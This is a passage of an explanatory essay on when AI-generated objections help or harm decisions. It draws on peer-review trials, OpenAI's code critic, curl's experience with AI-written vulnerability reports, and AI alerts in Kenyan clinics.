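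The harm from similar judgements depends on how people use them. A manager who decides alone is no worse off if managers elsewhere read the same list. If a sound objection leads them all to the right answer, the similarity is welcome. Similarity does harm when a group, such as a hiring committee or a panel of peer reviewers, relies on its members to notice different things, because they may all miss an issue that none of their lists includes.

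Recent work suggests that LLMs make ideas more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of this research, describes convergence across repeated answers from one model, across models from different developers, and among people who use LLMs to help them think of ideas. It also cites a finding that the variety each additional essay adds to a collection declines faster when the essays are written by a model than when they are written by people.

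The apparent size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Many convert each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how close the embeddings are. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with sorting ideas into categories. By both measures, people's ideas were more varied than those of an LLM with default settings, but the gap was two to three times as large with embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also reexamines the evidence for sameness. These studies are mostly about ideas, essays and stories. Objections to a particular plan may vary less even without AI, because the facts of the plan limit which objections make sense.

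### Possible remedies

People are most often advised to write down their own view before reading the AI's, but this is not enough. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, everyone answered first, yet the AI's reasoning still made people underuse what only they knew, and its answers made them overconfident. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's output before answering, so answering first may still have reduced the harm. But it may lead people to stick to a wrong first answer, as they mostly did in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

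Writing down reasons and facts first may work better than writing down a conclusion. A manager who notes that a key colleague is about to leave will still have that fact on the page after reading ten objections about something else. Listing facts also commits the manager to less than choosing a candidate does. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* distinguishes variety that comes from people's different starting points from variety that comes from how far each person then explores. Writing their own lists first would preserve some of the variety between people, because each would start from what they know. This is a reasonable inference, but none of these experiments tested it.

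There is better evidence for asking questions, though not yet from trials with LLMs. The mechanics and the public employees became less anchored after someone asked them for reasons, which they drew from their own knowledge. The questions were pointed, asking either why the number might be too high or why it might be too low. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose this wording because earlier research had found it more effective than asking for reasons in general. But a pointed question also sets the topic. "Could your favourite work alone for a year?" directs the manager's attention almost as firmly as the objection would, while "what do you know about this job that isn't in the advert?" lets the manager choose the topic. Chen and colleagues suggest studying an AI that asks what the user knows before it makes a recommendation, and add that people may not realise which of the facts they know are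 missing from the AI's information.

Drawing objections from several models helps less than one might hope. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more inventive. Some prompts produced rarer ideas, but models from different providers still gave similar ones. In Litvak's test with planted errors, by contrast, combining systems helped a great deal, though all of them missed the same omissions. Both results can hold because models may miss different errors in a text but still produce the same few alternatives when a question is open. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) warns that more assistants can also distract people or add to their mental load.

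A colleague who has not seen the LLM's list would probably add more variety than another model, at least for a decision that depends on local facts. In the hiring example, someone from the billing team could write down three concerns in ten minutes and would probably mention the software.

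## When do too many objections do harm?

A manager who asks two LLMs and a colleague for objections may end up with twenty. A longer list is more likely to include an objection that exposes a serious mistake, but it also contains more spurious concerns to check.

### Why an ideal reasoner would read them all

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good addressed the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should look for new evidence instead of acting on what they already have. Good proved that evidence that takes no resources to gather never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, and raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will change the best choice.

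Suppose the manager's favourite candidate has a 70% chance of succeeding. Success would be worth 100 points to the company, and failure would be worth nothing. A safer candidate is worth 60 points for certain. The manager would pick the favourite, for an expected 70 points. But the manager can first phone a referee, who warns employers about 60% of the people who go on to fail and 10% of those who go on to succeed.

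- There is a 25% chance of a warning. The favourite's chance of working out then falls to 28%, so the manager takes the safer candidate and gets 60 points.
- There is a 75% chance of no warning. The favourite's chance then rises to 84%, so the manager can expect 84 points.

The average is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 84, or 78 points, which is 8 more than without the call.

The general argument is short. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the manager can still choose the original favourite. The best choice after seeing the evidence is therefore at least as good as the favourite. Averaging over all the evidence e that might turn up gives, for options a,

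average over e of [max over a of E(payoff of a | e)] ≥ max over a of E(payoff of a)

Even unsound objections do an ideal reasoner no harm, because the reasoner knows how often objections of that kind are wrong and weights them accordingly. But the proof relies on assumptions that someone reading an LLM's list does not meet:

- The evidence is free, whereas objections take time to read and check.
- The reasoner gives every piece of evidence the right weight, whereas people may make too much of a weak point.
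- The reasoner knows how the evidence came to be selected, whereas an LLM's list may be one-sided in ways the reader does not allow for.

Readers can easily overlook how a list of objections was selected. Suppose some small flaws are each 1.2 times as common in bad plans as in good ones. If ten independent checks of a plan each found such a flaw, the odds that the plan is bad should rise by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six. But an LLM that has to list ten flaws may be able to find ten in almost any plan. If so, the list should leave the odds unchanged. A manager who started at 50% and treated the list as ten independent checks would end up 86% sure that the plan was bad.

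### The price of one more objection

Suppose four of the manager's twenty objections are sound, and each objection takes five minutes to check. Checking the whole list takes 100 minutes, or 25 minutes per sound objection. A filter could cut the list to five, of which three are sound. Checking all five takes 25 minutes, or about eight minutes per sound objection, but the manager never sees the fourth sound one.

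Whether the filter is worth using depends on the 15 objections it removes. Checking them would take another 75 minutes and turn up one more sound objection. At £60 an hour for the manager's time, that costs £75. If there is an even chance that the manager would act on the extra objection, checking is worthwhile only if the flaw it identifies would cost more than £150. The filter therefore suits buying an office chair better than hiring a head of support, where a mistake would cost far more than that.

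More generally, it is worth checking another objection if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the objection is sound, r is the chance that the user then acts on it, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. With £10,000 at stake and the same even chance of acting, an objection with more than one chance in a thousand of being sound would be worth five minutes.

This rule overrates long lists because it counts only time. People also stop reading before the end. If the objections come in random order and the manager gives up after eight, they will see an average of 1.6 of the four sound ones. The filtered list takes less time and shows them three.

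Unsound objections can also do damage. Of the 15 objections that the filter removed, 14 were unsound. Suppose each of these has a 5% chance of persuading the manager to drop a good part of the plan that matters as much as the flaw. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, which roughly offsets the even chance that the manager acts on the sound one. Higher stakes do not change this, because they make both mistakes worse. The 5% is only an illustration, but in the trial with COVID-19 claims, about half of the people who started with the right answer abandoned it after a one-sided false case.

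### How weak points affect strong ones

Trivial objections can do harm even when nobody believes they matter. Irrelevant facts weaken people's use of relevant ones. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981. In a typical experiment, people predict a student's grades from how many hours the student studies. When the researchers add details unrelated to grades, the predictions become less extreme, as though the hours mattered less.

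Warnings can weaken each other in the same way. In 2017, Sivanathan and Kakkar reported that people thought a drug was less dangerous when its advertisement listed both serious and minor side effects than when it listed only the serious ones. One explanation is that people average the severity of the side effects when they should add it. If the manager rates one objection 9 out of 10 for seriousness and two others 2 and 1, the average is 4, even though the two minor objections are additional problems with the plan.

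Careful readers can be misled too. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to have to justify their predictions were more affected by irrelevant details, apparently because they tried harder to use everything they had been given. A manager who has to explain a hiring decision to the board may likewise try to use every objection on an LLM's list, including the irrelevant ones.

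Long lists can also persuade people too much. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students who would not have to take the exam found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it found nine strong arguments more convincing than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less convincing than three weak ones. So a manager who skims a long list of objections might reject a good plan because of the list's length, and one who reads closely might dismiss a sound objection because of the weak ones around it.

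Coming up with many objections oneself can have a different effect. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as having been more predictable than it was. The usual advice is to think of other ways the event could have turned out, but the study found that trying to list ten made the bias worse. People seem to have taken the difficulty of listing ten as a sign that there were few real alternatives. By the same reasoning, a manager who struggles to think of ten reasons why a plan might fail could become more confident in it.

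When an AI lists the objections, users don't have to struggle to think of them, so the backfire effect should mostly disappear. Wänke, Bless and Biller tested something close to this in 1996. Some people wrote either three or seven arguments about public transport, and others only read the writers' arguments. The writers were more influenced by their own arguments when they had to produce three, whereas the readers were more influenced by seven. The backfire effect is therefore a reason for an AI not to ask users to come up with ten objections themselves. When the AI supplies the objections, the greater risks are dilution and users being persuaded by sheer number.

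### AI reviews of 22,977 papers

Peer review has provided some of the largest field tests of AI objections. At the AAAI-26 conference, a system built by Biswas and colleagues wrote a review for each of 22,977 papers, which also received at least two human reviews each. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation, so they supplied considerations and left the verdict to people. Generating all of them took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

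Authors and committee members then rated AI and human reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
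| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overstressing minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

(The text of the paper does not give a figure for the sixth criterion on which AI reviews did better.)

The AI reviews were good at finding points to raise but poor at judging which ones mattered. In written comments, people most often criticized the reviews for misjudging a paper's novelty and significance. They also criticized them for picking at small faults and for being so long that they made extra work for readers.

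Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. While 13.8% said the review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% said it had not.

Whether 13.8% is a good result depends on how long the reviews take to read. If a committee member spends ten minutes on each AI review, one evaluation changes for every 72 minutes of reading. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a decision about months of someone's work, provided most of the changes are improvements, which the survey could not show. The respondents were volunteers, and the two sets of ratings came from partly different people. Authors, for example, sent in 2,500 responses about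 human reviews but 575 about AI reviews.

### Trials of AI feedback

The trial at ICLR 2025 gives firmer evidence about behaviour because Thakkar and colleagues assigned AI feedback at random. The LLM's comments were about the reviews, not the papers, and most were requests to make vague criticisms more specific. The feedback led more reviewers to revise their reviews, but reviewers acted on only about 18% of the 69,836 comments.

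The feedback also affected authors, who had not received any AI comments. Their replies to reviews in the feedback group were 48 words longer on average, or about a million extra words over 22,467 reviews. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a specific criticism deserves a fuller reply. But the conference accepted 32.3% of papers in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues likewise found that allowing reviewers to use LLMs made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer with almost no effect on decisions.

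*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgement. Some comments also requested additions of little value. For example, one reviewer had complained that a paper tested only an unpopular family of models and suggested a better one. The LLM called this suggestion helpful, but proposed also asking the authors why they chose their models.

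*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger trial, covering 31,020 manuscripts that researchers had posted online in the first half of 2024. For about half of the manuscripts, the team emailed the authors a link to LLM feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing. Over the next month, papers with feedback averaged 0.044 revisions, compared with 0.039 for those without it.

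That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about 75 extra revisions across 15,542 papers. Many authors may never have opened the link, and the feedback arrived one to five months after they had posted their papers, so feedback probably does more for someone who asks for it than the trial shows. Some authors may also have revised simply because an email reminded them of the paper. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the revised papers were better. They found signs of more changes to substance, as opposed to wording, but describe this analysis as exploratory.

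The increase was statistically significant for less experienced or less prominent authors, authors outside English-speaking countries, and papers with fewer references, but not for their counterparts. This fits the idea that objections help most when people have few other critics, though Wang and colleagues do not report directly testing whether the groups differed. An established researcher who has already heard from several colleagues may gain little from another list of objections.

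### Bugs caught and false alarms

OpenAI's 2024 code critic shows how a developer can choose between more objections and fewer false ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes how they trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT, partly using code into which people had inserted bugs. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that did not exist.

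To control this, the researchers had the critic write many versions of each critique, with each version quoting the passages of code it objected to. They then chose the version with the highest value of

quality score + λ × number of quoted passages

where the quality score came from a separate model that had learned from people's ratings. A high λ favours long critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. A low λ favours short ones, which do the reverse. No single setting suits everybody: a student's homework calls for a lower λ than the software in a pacemaker.

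People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So reviewers could filter out some of the critic's false alarms, but this took time.

### Security reports to curl

The open-source project curl shows what happens when people send objections that others have to check. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that there are about 30 billion copies of it in phones, cars and other devices. He works on its security with a small team. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and someone on the team has to check it.

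The curl project began paying rewards for real vulnerabilities in 2019, and for years more than 15% of reports were genuine. In 2025 this fell to about 5%, as people sent false reports that an LLM had written or inspired. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for each real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

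Convincing reports took the longest to dismiss. In December 2023, Stenberg received one that was neatly written and proposed a fix. Nineteen minutes later, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the reported flaw. He asked repeated questions and didn't conclude until the afternoon that there was no flaw.

According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg asked people sending reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

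Soon afterwards, the reports became much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that false AI reports had not been a problem since March, but that reports were arriving more often. By mid-2026, the team was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. Real vulnerabilities take more work than false reports, which can simply be closed, because each one needs a fix, a public warning and an investigation of when the bug first appeared. In July 2026, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could recover.

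Many of the newer reports are sound but trivial. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the team made of them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of the lowest severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

(The proposed fix in the wrong report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.)

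Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but no user had ever run into most of these problems. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But in September, a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which in rare conditions could let an attacker run their own code on a user's device. Because billions of copies of curl are in use, one find like that can justify reading many trivial reports, if the team has enough people to do it.

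A low success rate is also easier to tolerate when the recipient controls the work. In October 2025, Stenberg (2025) reported in the newsletter *Daniel's week* that the team had finished reviewing 809 possible problems found by two AI tools. Only about 15% led to fixes, but Stenberg was pleased enough to continue working with the people behind both tools. One likely reason is that the team could work through the findings as a list rather than treat each one as an emergency.

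### Alerts in a clinic

Older systems that warn doctors about drug interactions are notorious for interrupting them while a patient waits. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Some overrides were reasonable, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

AI Consult, which OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tested in 2025, interrupts clinicians only for serious concerns, to avoid raising too many objections. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore the alert. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to look at the alert before continuing.

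*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits with and without AI Consult, using 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the system. It also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so the researchers could measure the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. That share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, then fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

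The improvement came only after Penda tracked how clinicians responded to alerts and had colleagues coach them in using the tool, so the colours alone may not have been enough. Over time, clinicians with access also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts instead of getting used to ignoring them. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

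### Ways to shorten the list

These cases suggest several ways to reduce the burden. The table applies some of them to the manager's twenty objections, of which four are sound:

| Method | Objections to check | Sound ones found | Minutes per sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 4 | 25 |
| Cap of five, random order | 5 | 1 on average | 25 |
| Cap of five, good ranking | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cap of five, perfect ranking | 5 | 4 | 6 |
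| Self-check that removes 12 unsound objections and 1 sound one | 7 | 3 | 12 |

Unless objections are ranked by importance, capping their number saves time only by finding fewer problems. A cap's usefulness therefore depends mainly on the ranking, which AI systems have struggled to do well. The AAAI-26 reviews raised many good points but overemphasised minor ones, and the scanner could not distinguish curl's vulnerabilities from its other bugs. A model trained on expert ratings may do better, since training greatly improved one model's ability to recognise bad objections.

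A cap on the number of objections can still help people attend to each one. Among the ICLR reviewers who revised their reviews, those who had received fewer comments acted on a larger share of them. Thakkar and colleagues did not vary the number of comments at random, so this may only mean that reviews with one fault are easier to fix than reviews with ten. A cap should also not become a quota, because an LLM would fill it even for a good plan. The ICLR system had no quota, and made no comments on 2,692 reviews because it found nothing to improve.

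Users could decide where to stop reading if the LLM stated its confidence in each objection. If its probabilities were accurate, the manager could use them as p in the rule above and read further down the list for a hire than for a chair. But seeing an LLM's confidence can make people overconfident. People who send objections may also have a reason to exaggerate. While curl paid rewards, reporters had an incentive to label every problem critical. The estimate of how likely an objection is to be true also needs to be separate from the estimate of how much it matters, because most of the scanner's reports were true but unimportant.

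Self-checking is better at removing false objections than trivial ones. A program can often test its own claim about code by running the code, and the scanner's reports included code that reproduced each problem. That probably helps explain why only one of the 45 was completely wrong, but it didn't stop the scanner from reporting 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The ICLR system targeted trivial objections directly, with a stage that removed nitpicking comments.

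Strict checks also remove objections that would have helped. The ICLR system had to be certain, and able to quote the passage, before it could tell a reviewer that the paper already answered a question, so it rarely did. When the AAAI-26 system was tested with planted errors, its final reviews left out some errors that an earlier stage had found.

Some remedies only move the work to other people. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and records about AI in research and peer review. It concludes that AI can produce papers and reviews quickly, but checking them still takes a lot of work, and safeguards shift that work around. Since late October 2026, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more volunteers will share it. However, attackers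 can also read about these vulnerabilities before they are fixed.

It may be better to make each objection quicker to dismiss. Stenberg asks people who report vulnerabilities to begin with a few sentences in their own words on the problem and the harm it could do. The manager could ask an LLM to start each objection the same way. If this let the manager set aside ten trivial objections in half a minute each, the list of twenty would take 55 minutes instead of 100. The manager would still see all four sound objections, but would have to be careful not to dismiss one after reading only its summary.
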